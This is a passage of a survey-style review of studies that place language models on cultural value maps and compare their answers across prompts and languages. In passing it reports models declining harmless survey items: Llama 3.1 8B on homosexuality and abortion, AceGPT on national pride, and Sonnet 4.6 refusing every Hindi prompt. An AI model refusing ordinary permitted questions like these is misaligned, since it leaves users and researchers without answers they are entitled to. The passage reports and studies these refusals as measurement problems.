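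The instruction asks for the answers of an average human being, and the survey shows roughly what those are. A model that reproduced those answers would be near the middle of the map, but GPT-4o was beside Finland. GPT-4o may represent the average person inaccurately, or its answers may reflect its own outlook despite the instruction, and the design cannot separate these explanations. Naming a country in the instruction moved GPT-4o closer to 71% of the countries, but its distance from Finland grew from 0.20 to 2.43.

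Tao and colleagues suggest three possible causes of the lean towards self-expression: the English prompts, the training text, and the values of a development team based in the United States. Because they tested only one developer's models in one language, they could not test these explanations against each other.

### Twelve models and thirty prompts

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models and asked how reliable the models' positions are. They collected the commercial models' answers in May 2026 and the others' in July, and published in August. Nine of the twelve are small models with public weights and at most 8 billion parameters, so the panel only partly resembles the chatbots most people use.

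Nguyen and Ahmad calibrated the map on the 88 countries with complete data for all ten questions. Each model then answered under thirty system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. Ten were the neutral prompts from the earlier study, ten were friendly ("We'd love to hear your genuine perspective"), and ten were what Nguyen and Ahmad call combative, though "be frank" is about the strongest wording in them. All thirty described the model as a human being, a person or a world citizen.

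The table gives each model's average position under the neutral tone. Nguyen and Ahmad grouped the models by the region they are meant for, so AceGPT, a Saudi-Chinese model built for Arabic, counts as Middle Eastern. The last column gives the number of questions on which a model's answers were too noisy, according to a test explained below.

| Model | Region | Self-expression (x) | Secular-rational (y) | Noisy questions |
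|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Western | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | Western | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Western | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Western | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Western | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Western | – | – | 4 of 8 |
| Mistral 7B | Western | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | East Asian | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
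| Qwen2.5 3B | East Asian | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | East Asian | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi 6B | East Asian | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| AceGPT 7B | Middle Eastern | – | – | 4 of 9 |

All ten models that have a position on the map, including the four Chinese ones, are on the self-expression side. This is the most robust result among studies that place models on the map, because it has now held for several developers in more than one country. Having an American developer therefore cannot fully explain the result, but English prompts still could, since Nguyen and Ahmad also asked every question in English.

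They also report that the average of the ten models, (2.97, 0.59), is only 0.39 units from the earlier study's reference point of (3.35, 0.50). This closeness is limited support because the individual models range from 0.88 to 6.05 on one axis and from −1.72 to 3.96 on the other. GPT-4o mini, for example, is 3.5 units from the reference point.

The two maps may not have the same units either. Tao and colleagues ran the component analysis on individual people, then averaged the scores by country. Nguyen and Ahmad ran it on the country averages but kept the same rescaling constants. Countries differ from each other less than people do, so a given answer is more standard deviations from the mean in Nguyen and Ahmad's analysis. In the invented example, if country averages had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 3, the answer of 10 would have z = 3. This stretches the map, which may partly explain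 why GPT-4o mini is so far to the right.

### How far the prompt moves a model

When Nguyen and Ahmad changed only the tone of the instruction, Mistral 7B moved by up to 2.41 units and Qwen2.5 3B by at most 0.11. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone moved models towards self-expression and secular values, and the combative tone raised the secular coordinate by 0.51.

As Nguyen and Ahmad stress, 2.4 units is comparable to distances between actual countries, but Mistral is an extreme case. It gave usable answers on the importance of God under only 18 of the 30 prompts, and those answers had a standard deviation of 3.74 on a ten-point scale. Not every model is likely to move this much.

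To measure the problem question by question, Nguyen and Ahmad defined a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

The first term, σ_seed, is the standard deviation of a model's answers over ten runs of one prompt, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation over the thirty prompts. The denominator, σ_culture, is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. For GPT-4o on the post-materialist question, the three values are 0.42, 1.14 and 0.67, which gives a ratio of about 2.3. One run of that question is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-4o differs from the other models.

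The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question combinations (42%) that Nguyen and Ahmad could score. Abortion was the least reliable question, with a median ratio of 1.38, and the autonomy index was the most reliable, with a median of 0. Commercial models were more reliable than open ones (median ratios of 0.46 and 1.05), though GPT-4o was among the least reliable. The figures for commercial models are probably too low because the researchers could not vary the random draw properly for all of them, which is why Claude's σ_seed is 0 on every question.

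The 42% figure depends on how one combines the two kinds of noise. Adding their standard deviations treats the errors as always pushing in the same direction. If one treats the errors as independent and takes the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations, roughly a third of the combinations are above 1, based on the published figures. The ratio also applies to a single run of a single question. An average over ten prompts is steadier because some of the errors cancel, but averaging does not remove the effect of a change of tone that moves all ten answers in the same direction.

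The denominator's name is misleading, because it measures only how much these twelve models differ from each other and does not include countries. In a panel of very similar models, the denominator would be smaller, and the same amount of noise would produce a higher ratio. A high ratio therefore means that the question separates the models poorly, but it does not directly show whether a model's position can be told apart from Sweden's or Jordan's.

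A model's answers can also change often between prompts even when its ratio is low. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a ratio of only 0.57 on the justifiability of homosexuality, but its answer under 25 of the other 29 prompts differed from its answer under the first. The ratio stayed low because the models disagree widely on this question. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Mistral chose 10 whenever they answered. Claude's answers had a standard deviation of 1.23 on the ten-point scale, so most of the changes were small.

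Two models have no position on the map because it requires answers to all ten questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave no usable answer on homosexuality or abortion under any of the thirty prompts, and AceGPT gave none on national pride. Those prompts ran at temperature 0. At temperature 1, AceGPT answered the national pride question in five of ten runs. A refusal matters more here than in a Schwartz questionnaire, which has several items for each value. The questions that distinguish countries best are also the ones that developers are likely to treat as sensitive.

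To get AceGPT to answer, Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is. The new wording avoided some refusals but made the question the least reliable of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. With the survey's own wording, the median fell to 0.95.

### Comparing developers on the map

The map positions Nguyen and Ahmad report don't support the idea that a developer, or a developer's country, has a characteristic place on the map. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, from the same company and tested under the same protocol, are 3.05 units apart. Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, both from Alibaba, are 4.82 apart. GPT-4o is only 0.52 from Yi 6B, a Chinese model, and 0.83 from Qwen2.5 7B. A researcher comparing one American model with one Chinese model would find almost no difference between GPT-4o and Yi 6B, but a very large one between GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 3B.

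Tone also makes the models harder to compare. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are 2.39 units apart, about as far as Mistral moved when the tone changed. Those two models may move less than Mistral, but readers can't tell from a study that reports only one position per model. A gap between two models is meaningful only if it is larger than the distance each model moves under another reasonable prompt.

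Nguyen and Ahmad also conclude that training text does not determine a model's position, which goes further than their data allow. They argue that if it did, a model trained for Arabic should have moved towards Arab countries, and AceGPT did not. But AceGPT has no position, because one of its answers is missing. Filling in that answer with the midpoint of the scale put it near East Asia and Eastern Europe, a result they rightly do not trust. AceGPT also answered in English, and its Arabic answers might have been different. The spread among the three Qwen models is better evidence. They are close relatives trained on similar text, so something other than the language of that text must explain their different positions.

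### 106 models in Schwartz's ten dimensions

In a much larger study, *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (September 2026) used World Values Survey questions without the map. They compared 106 models, 23 closed and 83 open, with about 95,000 respondents to the survey's seventh wave. They claim that models form a narrow cluster outside the range of human values, and they call this "value crystallization".

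Each model answered 242 survey questions under 625 invented backgrounds, which cover every combination of five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and the persona's place in a hierarchy. The researchers converted the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options into scores on Schwartz's ten values. Each model therefore has a cloud of points in ten dimensions, with one point for each background. The human respondents form a cloud for each country, with one point for each person.

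Zhang and colleagues report a total of about 31.8 million queries for 106 models, or 300,000 per model. The paper also gives a figure of 150,000 per model, which is close to the 151,250 obtained by multiplying 242 questions by 625 backgrounds and would make the total only 16.0 million. They may have counted direct answers and answers after step-by-step reasoning separately, since they collected both, but the paper does not explain the difference.

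To compare two clouds, they use the 2-Wasserstein distance. One can think of it as the least effort needed to move one cloud onto the other, where effort is the squared distance each point travels. If both clouds have the bell shape of a normal distribution, the squared distance has two parts:

W₂² = ‖μ_m − μ_h‖² + Tr(Σ_m + Σ_h − 2(Σ_m^{1/2} Σ_h Σ_m^{1/2})^{1/2}).

The first part is the squared distance between μ_m and μ_h, the means of the model's cloud and the human cloud. The second part compares the clouds' spread and shape, which the covariance matrices Σ_m and Σ_h describe. For a single value, the second part reduces to the squared difference between the two standard deviations. If people average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a model averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, then W₂² = 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10. The distance is about 0.32, and the difference in means accounts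 for 90% of its square.

The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484. Most models were farther than that from even their closest country. On average, the difference in means made up about 91.9% of the squared distance, so the claim that models lie outside the human range depends almost entirely on their averages.

### Whether the models are outside the human range

A model's average can be far from a country's even when both put the values in the same order of priority. Zhang and colleagues turn each answer into a number from 0 to 1 and average the numbers for each value, but they describe no centring step. A model that rates everything a little higher than people do will therefore score higher on all ten values. A uniform rise of *d* on ten values moves a point by *d* × √10, so a rise of only 0.153 on each value gives a distance of 0.484, as large as the greatest distance between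 countries.

The human results show signs of this problem. Zhang and colleagues sorted the respondents into five groups, and one group, with 24.4% of the people, scores low on all ten values. Some of its members may care little about any of them, but others probably just avoid the top of a rating scale. Centring both sets of scores would show how much of the distance remains.

The backgrounds also affect the averages. The models answered while imagining situations such as economic hardship or danger, which survey interviewers do not ask people to do. Zhang and colleagues show elsewhere in the paper that strong pressure lowers some scores considerably.

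The figure of 0.484 is the distance between two countries' clouds, and individuals differ far more than national averages do. The centre of the smallest of the five groups, with 10.5% of respondents, is 0.691 from the average of all people. Claude Opus 4.6 is 0.608 from that average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is 0.643. Two Hunyuan models, from the Chinese company Tencent, are at 0.505 and 0.410, both less than the 0.527 that Zhang and colleagues give as the typical distance between people. A model can therefore differ from every country's average and still be within the range of ordinary people. This does not prove that it resembles anyone, because it could be as far from the average as the people in the smallest group but in another direction.

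Zhang and colleagues also plot the models and humans using UMAP, a method that reduces ten dimensions to two and is designed to keep neighbouring points close together. In the plot, the models form tight clusters at the edge of the human points. UMAP distorts larger distances, so the gap between these clusters and the human points is poor evidence of a gap in the original data.

The word "narrow" is also a problem because a country's cloud reflects differences between people, while a model's cloud reflects one model answering against different backgrounds. The human equivalent would be one person answering the survey 625 times in different circumstances, and we would expect that person's answers to vary less than a nation's. Using probabilities shrinks the model's cloud further, because it averages out the randomness of single answers, which remains in the human data.

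The comparison is mixed even at face value. By the paper's count, only 11 of 21 representative models have less spread than the least varied country. Zhang and colleagues describe closed models as the most tightly packed, but in the two-dimensional picture these have a higher average dispersion than open models (0.159 against 0.110). A test of whether models are less diverse than people would treat each of the 106 models as a single respondent and compare the spread among them with the spread among people.

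### Whether the scores measure Schwartz's values

The World Values Survey has no questions about Schwartz's ten values, so Zhang and colleagues had to decide which value each question measures. They had five language models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1) label every question, and used the majority label. At least four of the five are also among the models whose values the study measures.

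The label that Zhang and colleagues give as an example of a reliable one looks wrong. All five models assigned a question about how important friends are in the respondent's life to stimulation and conformity, and the paper takes the unanimous vote as a sign of high confidence. But benevolence fits friendship far better than either of those values. If five models trained on much the same text make the same mistake, their agreement cannot reveal it. Human experts on Schwartz's theory could have labelled a sample of the questions as a check.

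Some values may also depend on very few questions. In a later part of the study, which tests ways of changing two models' values, the reported changes in power come in steps of about a sixth, and those in stimulation in steps of an eighth. Averaging two four-option questions would produce steps of a sixth, and averaging two five-option questions would produce steps of an eighth. If the main comparison also relies on so few questions, one odd label could alter a model's whole profile.

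The resulting profiles look strange next to direct questionnaire results:

| Respondents | Distance from human average | Three highest values |
|---|---|---|
| All people in the survey | – | Universalism, power, conformity |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.079 | Stimulation, self-direction, hedonism |
| GPT-4o | 0.952 | Stimulation, universalism, achievement |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 | Stimulation, hedonism, universalism |
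| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 | Achievement, stimulation, conformity |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 | Universalism, hedonism, benevolence |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.920 | Stimulation, self-direction, achievement |

Of the 22 models in Zhang and colleagues' table, 15 have stimulation among their three highest values, 11 have achievement, and only six have benevolence. In the PVQ-RR results of Hadar-Shoval and colleagues, by contrast, all four chatbots were below the human median on achievement. GPT-3.5 was the only one not above the median on self-direction, which is the second-highest value of GPT-3.5 Turbo in Zhang and colleagues' table. Some disagreement is expected, because the two studies used different versions and a value's rank within a profile is not the same as its position relative to the human median. But this much disagreement suggests that the two methods measure different things.

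The row for people is more informative because the correct order is known. Power comes second in that row and benevolence is missing, whereas in Schwartz and Bardi's national samples benevolence came first and power last. The scoring method is therefore wrong even for people, before it is applied to a language model. Until its labels reproduce the known human order from human answers, the study gives no reason to believe that GPT-5 values excitement above everything else.

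## The same value questions asked in different languages

Almost all the results so far come from English prompts. A model often answers the same question differently in another language. One can judge how much this matters by comparing the change with the differences between models.

The invented scores below are three models' answers to whether divorce is justifiable, from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

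| Model | English | German | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 3 |

The effect of language is the average difference between one model's answers in the three languages. Model A's answers differ by 0, 2 and 2, an average of 1.33. The average is also 1.33 for model B and is 2.67 for model C, so the overall average is 1.78. The effect of the model is the average difference between the models' answers in one language. This is 2.00 in English, 0.67 in German and 2.00 in Arabic, so the overall average is 1.56. In this example, changing the language alters an answer slightly more than changing the model does.

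Every model's score drops by two points from English to Arabic, so the gaps between models stay the same and a comparison made in English also holds in Arabic. The drop probably comes from something the models share, such as the wording of the Arabic question or the Arabic text in their training data. From English to German, only model C's score changes, rising to match model B's, so the English comparison does not hold in German. This change probably comes from model C's own training.

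Neither kind of shift shows that models adapt to the people who speak a language. Suppose people surveyed in Arabic average 3 on this question and people surveyed in English average 6. When model A drops from 8 to 6, it gets two points closer to both groups and now matches the English speakers exactly. A model that starts out more permissive than everyone will get closer to everyone by becoming stricter. To show adaptation, a study has to compare the model's answers with human answers and find that they move more toward speakers of the prompt language than toward other people.

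### Thirty-two models in eight European languages

In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) tested whether multilingual models are "polyglots", which give the same answer in every language, or "multitudes", which behave like a collection of single-language models, each with its own values. They presented the study at EACL, a European computational linguistics conference, in March 2026.

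Their questions come from the European Values Study, which has questionnaires in many languages. An existing collection paired the translations, but some pairs were wrong. For example, the Portuguese questionnaire asks once how much confidence people have in various institutions and then lists them, while the English one repeats the question for each institution. So the collection had matched the repeated English question with the Portuguese name for the United Nations. The researchers redid the matching, inspected about 500 doubtful cases by hand, and released 142 questions in Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

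The experiment used the 24 questions with five answer options, which cover work, family, the environment, and concern for other people. All 32 models answered ten of these questions, and the seven most consistent models also answered the other 14. All the models have public weights, and they include the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, which newer versions have since replaced.

Labat and colleagues also varied features of the prompt that should not matter. They used all 120 possible orders of the five options, labelled the options with letters or numbers, and ended the prompt with nothing, a space or a new line. With eight languages, this makes 5,760 prompts per question. They took the option label with the highest probability as the answer, so the answers don't depend on random sampling.

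The simplest measure of consistency is the share of these prompts that produce a model's most common answer. A model choosing at random would score about 20%. The table compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions on the ten questions that every model answered.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.6% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 40.0% | 55.8% |
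| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.6% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.7% | 42.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 30.4% | 40.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 20.9% | 25.1% |

The tuned version was more consistent than the base version in every pair tested. Larger size improved consistency less reliably. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B was less consistent than the base version of the 8B model, and Gemma 2 27B stayed close to chance even after tuning. Some of the gain from size disappears if agreeing and agreeing strongly are treated as the same answer. On that coarser scale, over all 24 questions, the tuned Qwen2.5 7B scored 68.9% and the tuned 32B version scored 64.4%.

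Only seven of the 32 models scored above 40%. The other 25 changed their answers so often when the options were reordered that one can't say much about how language affects them.

### Separating language from noise

For the seven consistent models, Labat and colleagues measured how much one learns about a model's response from knowing the language of the question. This quantity is the mutual information between the response R and the language L:

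I(R; L) = H(R) − H(R | L).

H(R) is the entropy of the responses, which measures their uncertainty in bits. It is 0 if the model always gives the same response, and 1.58 if it agrees, disagrees and stays neutral equally often. H(R | L) is the average uncertainty that remains once one knows the language. A model that always agrees in four languages and always disagrees in the other four has an entropy of 1 bit, and knowing the language removes all of it, so the mutual information is also 1 bit. A model that agrees with half of the prompts and disagrees with the other half in every language has the same entropy, but its mutual information is 0 because its responses don't depend on the language.

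The mutual information with language, averaged over the 24 questions, ranged from 0.19 bits for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.35 bits for Qwen2.5 7B. For the order of the options, it ranged from 0.21 to 0.26 bits. The option labels and the end of the prompt made almost no difference.

Labat and colleagues conclude that language is more informative about a response than any other feature of the prompt. This holds for all seven models only after a normalisation, which divides the mutual information between the feature and the responses by the average of their entropies. The feature's entropy is 6.9 bits for 120 option orders but only 3 bits for eight languages, so the normalisation raises language's score relative to option order's. Some correction is reasonable, because a feature with 120 values will seem somewhat informative by chance. But on the raw figures, option order matters more than language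 for four of the seven models, so for most of them translating the question changes the answers about as much as shuffling the options does.

The effect of language varies widely between questions. The table gives the mutual information averaged over the seven models. For three of the models, it also gives the number of languages in which the most common response was to agree, stay neutral or disagree, in that order.

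| Statement | Bits | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People need a job to develop their talents fully | 0.56 | 7, 0, 1 | 3, 4, 1 | 7, 1, 0 |
| Caring for a seriously ill parent is mainly the adult child's duty | 0.43 | 8, 0, 0 | 5, 2, 1 | 7, 1, 0 |
| Work should always come first | 0.39 | 2, 3, 3 | 0, 3, 5 | 5, 1, 2 |
| Having children is a duty to society | 0.38 | 1, 1, 6 | 1, 0, 7 | 3, 1, 4 |
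| Homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples | 0.15 | 8, 0, 0 | 8, 0, 0 | 8, 0, 0 |
| I would give part of my income to prevent pollution | 0.14 | 8, 0, 0 | 8, 0, 0 | 8, 0, 0 |
| Men have more right to a job when jobs are scarce | 0.12 | 0, 0, 8 | 0, 0, 8 | 0, 0, 8 |

The models' answers vary by language mostly on work and family duties, and are nearly uniform on equality and some environmental questions. Where a model gives the same answer in every language, it also tends to agree with the other models. Labat and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness may explain this pattern, since developers penalise discriminatory replies but have less reason to train a view on whether work should come before leisure. They also consider whether what a model learns in one language carries over only partly to the others.

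At least some of the shifts are specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B agrees with the statement about needing a job in all but one language, while Qwen2.5 72B agrees in all but five. The answer to a question can also vary by language in one model but not in another. Llama 3.1 70B agrees in all eight languages that adult children should care for an ill parent, whereas Llama 3.1 8B agrees in three and disagrees in five.

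The models answer the question about men's right to jobs similarly across languages because their answers to it vary little whatever changes in the prompt. The average entropy is only 0.32 bits, of which language accounts for 0.12 bits, or 38%. On needing a job, language accounts for only a slightly larger share, 0.56 of 1.31 bits, or 43%. Answers to the claim that environmental threats are exaggerated have a similar entropy, 1.34 bits, but language accounts for just 15% of it, so most of the variation occurs within each language.

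Labat and colleagues did not compare the models with human respondents, although the translated questions would make this possible. Their results show that some answers change with the language of the question, but not whether they become closer to the answers of people who speak that language.

### Why professional translations matter

Most earlier multilingual studies relied on machine translation. A human or machine translator might choose a word for "duty" that suggests a legal obligation in one language and a moral one in another. A model could then answer differently because the meaning of the question had changed. Professional survey translators try to prevent this, and the World Values Survey keeps the wording of repeated questions from one wave to the next.

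Official translations also make the comparison with human respondents fairer, because people in the country answered the same questions in the same words. But they don't guarantee that the questions are equivalent across languages. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about a political questionnaire, and supplements the official versions with machine translations and paraphrases.

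National questionnaires can also differ on purpose. In the British version of the European study, five of the 24 items name a country or its people. One, for example, asks about concern for elderly people in Great Britain. Labat and colleagues kept the country names of each national version, so on these items the language and the country change together. None of the four items with the strongest language effects is among these five.

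Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found that large models give relatively consistent answers when questions are translated. They used GPT-4 to write questions on more than 300 topics and translate them between English, Chinese, German and Japanese. The set has about 8,000 questions, including translations and paraphrases. The models, which included GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3, were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

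This contradicts the European study less than it seems to. Moore and colleagues included many uncontroversial questions, so average consistency can be high even if a model's answer about euthanasia changes with the language. They also measured consistency differently, by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the options. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 55% in English and 45% in German, the divergence is only 0.007, although the preferred answer has changed. If the probability falls from 95% to 5%, the divergence is 0.71. Labat and colleagues compared only the preferred answers, so they would count both cases as a complete reversal.

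The choice of measure may also explain why the two studies disagree about tuning. Moore and colleagues found base models more consistent than tuned ones, while Labat and colleagues found the opposite. If a base model gives the options nearly equal probabilities in every language, those probabilities will be similar across languages, but a small change in the prompt is enough to alter its top answer.

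### Whether models move towards a language's speakers

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compared eight models' answers with people's answers to 144 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. The models included GPT-4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3 70B.

They did not ask the models for their own opinions. The prompt told each model to state what percentage of people would choose each option, "based on your understanding of how humans may respond". They then calculated how many steps along the answer scale one would have to move the average predicted answer to reproduce the human distribution. The alignment score for a question is

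A = 1 − average number of steps / (number of options − 1),

and the researchers averaged it over the questions. If a model predicts that everyone will choose the first of four options, and everyone actually chooses the second, the score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

When asked in English, GPT-5 had the highest average score over the 66 countries and regions, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but only 0.786 for Egypt and 0.788 for Myanmar. It did not fit China especially well, although its developer is Chinese. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-3.5 and Aya 23 did not predict any country's answers better than the average of all human answers did.

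To test the effect of language, Liu and colleagues chose ten countries where the survey had used only one language: Argentina, Chile and Uruguay (Spanish), Brazil, China, Germany, Japan, Russia, South Korea and Vietnam. They used the official translations of the questions and compared three kinds of prompt. The first named no country, the second told the model to answer as a member of the country's population, and the third added real answer distributions from that country for five other questions. The table gives the average scores across the eight models.

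| Prompt | China, in English | China, in Chinese | Germany, in English | Germany, in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| Country named | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Country named, with five real distributions | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.890 |

Prompting in the country's language improved the fit in over 82% of the 240 combinations of model, country and kind of prompt. This is the best evidence that using a language can move answers towards those of its speakers, but the gain is modest. With no country named, Chinese prompts raised the average score for China by 0.024, or about a fifth of a step on a ten-point question. DeepSeek-R1's score for China rose by 0.032 to 0.850, still well below its score for the United States in English. GPT-5's score for Germany fell slightly, from 0.883 to 0.880, when the prompt was in German.

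A model asked in Chinese how "humans" will respond may reasonably predict the answers of Chinese people without changing its own answer to the question. The comparison also matches each language only with countries where it is spoken. If Chinese prompts improved the predictions for Germany too, the improvement would not be specific to Chinese speakers, as with the invented model A.

Spanish offers a partial check because people in many countries speak it. Liu and colleagues found prompt language less effective for Spanish, and suggest that a Spanish prompt may move a model towards the average opinion of Spanish-speaking countries rather than that of one country, such as Uruguay. This would be expected if the model used the language as evidence of whose answers to predict.

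The result of Liu and colleagues seems to conflict with earlier work by Durmus and colleagues (2023), who translated survey questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish and found that this did not bring the answers of Anthropic's Claude closer to those of people who speak these languages. But Durmus and colleagues used machine translations and the probabilities of the answer options, while Liu and colleagues used official translations and predictions the models stated in words. The models also differ, so it is unclear which difference produced the improvement.

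Liu and colleagues also compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with three successive waves of the survey, on 75 questions that all three share. Both models fitted the latest wave best. They mention recent human feedback and the growth of online text as possible reasons. But their choice of countries may favour this result. They kept only countries where a model's score in the latest wave was within 0.02 of the score from using the global average as the prediction. Since the models usually do worse than that average, this tends to select countries that a model happens to fit well in that wave.

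### Whether answers vary as much as populations do

In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) looked at the differences between countries instead of how well the model fits each one. They put 13 questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study to GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model. Respondents rate on a ten-point scale how justifiable something is, such as cheating on taxes, abortion or the death penalty. The model answered ten times in every language the surveys had used, and the researchers averaged the answers.

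They then gave each country a score based on the languages of its interviews. In Switzerland, 70% of respondents used German, 25% French and 5% Italian, so the Swiss score is a weighted average of the model's answers in those three languages. To compare two countries, they calculated the root mean square of the differences between them across the questions, once for the model's scores and once for the human averages.

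The model's answers varied considerably between languages, but the languages with similar answers did not belong to the same families. Its answers were closest to human opinion in English-speaking and Western European countries. They differed less between Western and non-Western countries than people's answers did, but tended to differ slightly more within each group.

GPT-4o mini gave answers that condemned offences such as taking bribes and dodging fares almost everywhere, and more strongly than people do. On personal matters such as divorce, abortion and homosexuality, its answers in all languages clustered within the range of answers from Western populations. People reject political violence nearly everywhere, while the model's answers on it varied more between countries.

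The paper contradicts itself on whether the model is stricter or more permissive than non-Western populations about personal matters. One passage describes it as stricter. But the paper also reports that Western populations are more accepting and that the model's answers fall within the Western range, which would make the model more permissive. The reduced variation does not depend on which description is right.

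Some of the reduction comes from the method. Countries that share a language get the same scores from the model, even if their people disagree. Kenya's score is 86% English and 14% Swahili, because most of its respondents used English. If the model rated divorce 8 in English and 3 in Swahili, Kenya would score 7.3 and look very similar to Britain. English also has a large weight in Nigeria and Singapore. Some of the similarity between Western and non-Western countries would appear even if the model adapted perfectly to the typical speaker of each language.

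Shared languages do not explain why answers on bribery are uniform, or why answers on personal matters cluster in the Western range across all languages. At least in GPT-4o mini, answers vary with language but do not reproduce the differences between populations.

### Questions that a model answers in only one language

A model may also answer a question in one language and decline it in another. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, measured this with nine models in Chinese and English. They used seven psychological questionnaires on personality, moral judgement and related subjects, with 157 items in total. None is a Schwartz inventory or the World Values Survey. In April 2026, they gave each model the full set five times in each language, sending every item in a separate request.

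The researchers asked each question up to five times until the model gave a usable answer. They counted a question as unanswered only if all five attempts failed, so the models declined more often at first than the figures show. Unanswered questions include those where the model refused outright, said the question does not apply to an AI, or gave a reply that the researchers could not match to an option.

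Every model left more items unanswered in English than in Chinese, with averages of 17.2% and 9.5%. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, left 34.1% unanswered in English and 6.5% in Chinese. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest shares, at 44.9% and 30.7%. The Claude models left only about 3% unanswered overall. Models often failed to answer items about extraversion, emotional stability and loyalty, which presuppose feelings or group membership. They nearly always answered items about dominance or harming others.

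Unanswered items make scores harder to compare, because Shao and colleagues average whichever items a model answered. Suppose a model would rate five loyalty items 5, 5, 4, 2 and 2, for an average of 3.6. If it declines to answer the last two in English, its English average is 4.7, although no rating has changed. More than a quarter of the loyalty items went unanswered, so one should check any difference in loyalty between languages on the items that the model answered in both.

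Across the models, Chinese prompts tended to raise scores for loyalty, authority and purity, and lower the score for fairness. They also raised dominance scores, which does not clearly fit a move towards a more traditional Chinese outlook. The study compared the models with people only on personality traits, so it does not show that the moral scores moved towards those of Chinese speakers.

Despite these shifts, much of what distinguishes the models carried over between languages. Shao and colleagues trained a program to identify the nine models from their answers in one language, then tested it on their answers in the other. The best versions identified 78% of the Chinese answer sets after training on English, and 73% of the English ones after training on Chinese. Guessing would identify 11%.

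### A small test of recent models

A 2026 forum post, *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, reports an informal test of two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and the larger Opus 4.6, and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The author asked the models in four languages to rate sensitive topics from 0 to 100 by "how important and positive they are for society", with 20 samples for each combination of topic, model and language.

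Arabic prompts generally produced lower scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher scores for religion, including Islam and Christianity. The direction of the shift was broadly similar across models. It matches the more conservative opinions that surveys find in most Arabic-speaking countries, although the author did not measure how close the models' answers were to human ones. The 20 samples reduce the random variation between runs of the same prompt, but they don't show whether a differently worded Arabic prompt would have had the same effect.

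The answers to Chinese prompts are harder to explain as adaptation to local values. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 gave homosexuality relatively high scores in Chinese, whereas surveys in China have usually found low acceptance. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech changed comparatively little. The stable gender equality scores agree with the European study, but the Arabic result suggests that the uniform answers about same-sex parents in eight European languages may not extend to other languages.

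Sonnet 4.6 scored nearly every topic between 60 and 70 in the other languages but refused all 20 times in Hindi. No other model did this in any language, so the refusal is an extreme case of a shift peculiar to one model. Testing Sonnet only in English would not have revealed it.

The average standard deviation across languages was 6.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 6.9 for Opus 4.6, compared with 4.2 for each of the two smaller models. The difference between the larger and smaller models was not statistically significant. The author warns that the test is too small to prove that a model has a separate set of values for each language.

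Models' behavior in real conversations may also vary by language. *One Model, Many Personalities*, a newsletter article by hilaryan about research by Anthropic, reports that Claude is more deferential in Arabic and more inclined to challenge the user in English and Russian. These differences in manner need not reflect different priorities among values.

None of the studies that report results by language used a Schwartz questionnaire. Zhang and Han's Chinese trials lack separate scores, so they do not fill this gap. A Schwartz profile might shift less between languages than an opinion on abortion does, because basic values depend less on circumstances than attitudes do, but the evidence so far cannot confirm this.

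### Bilingual people

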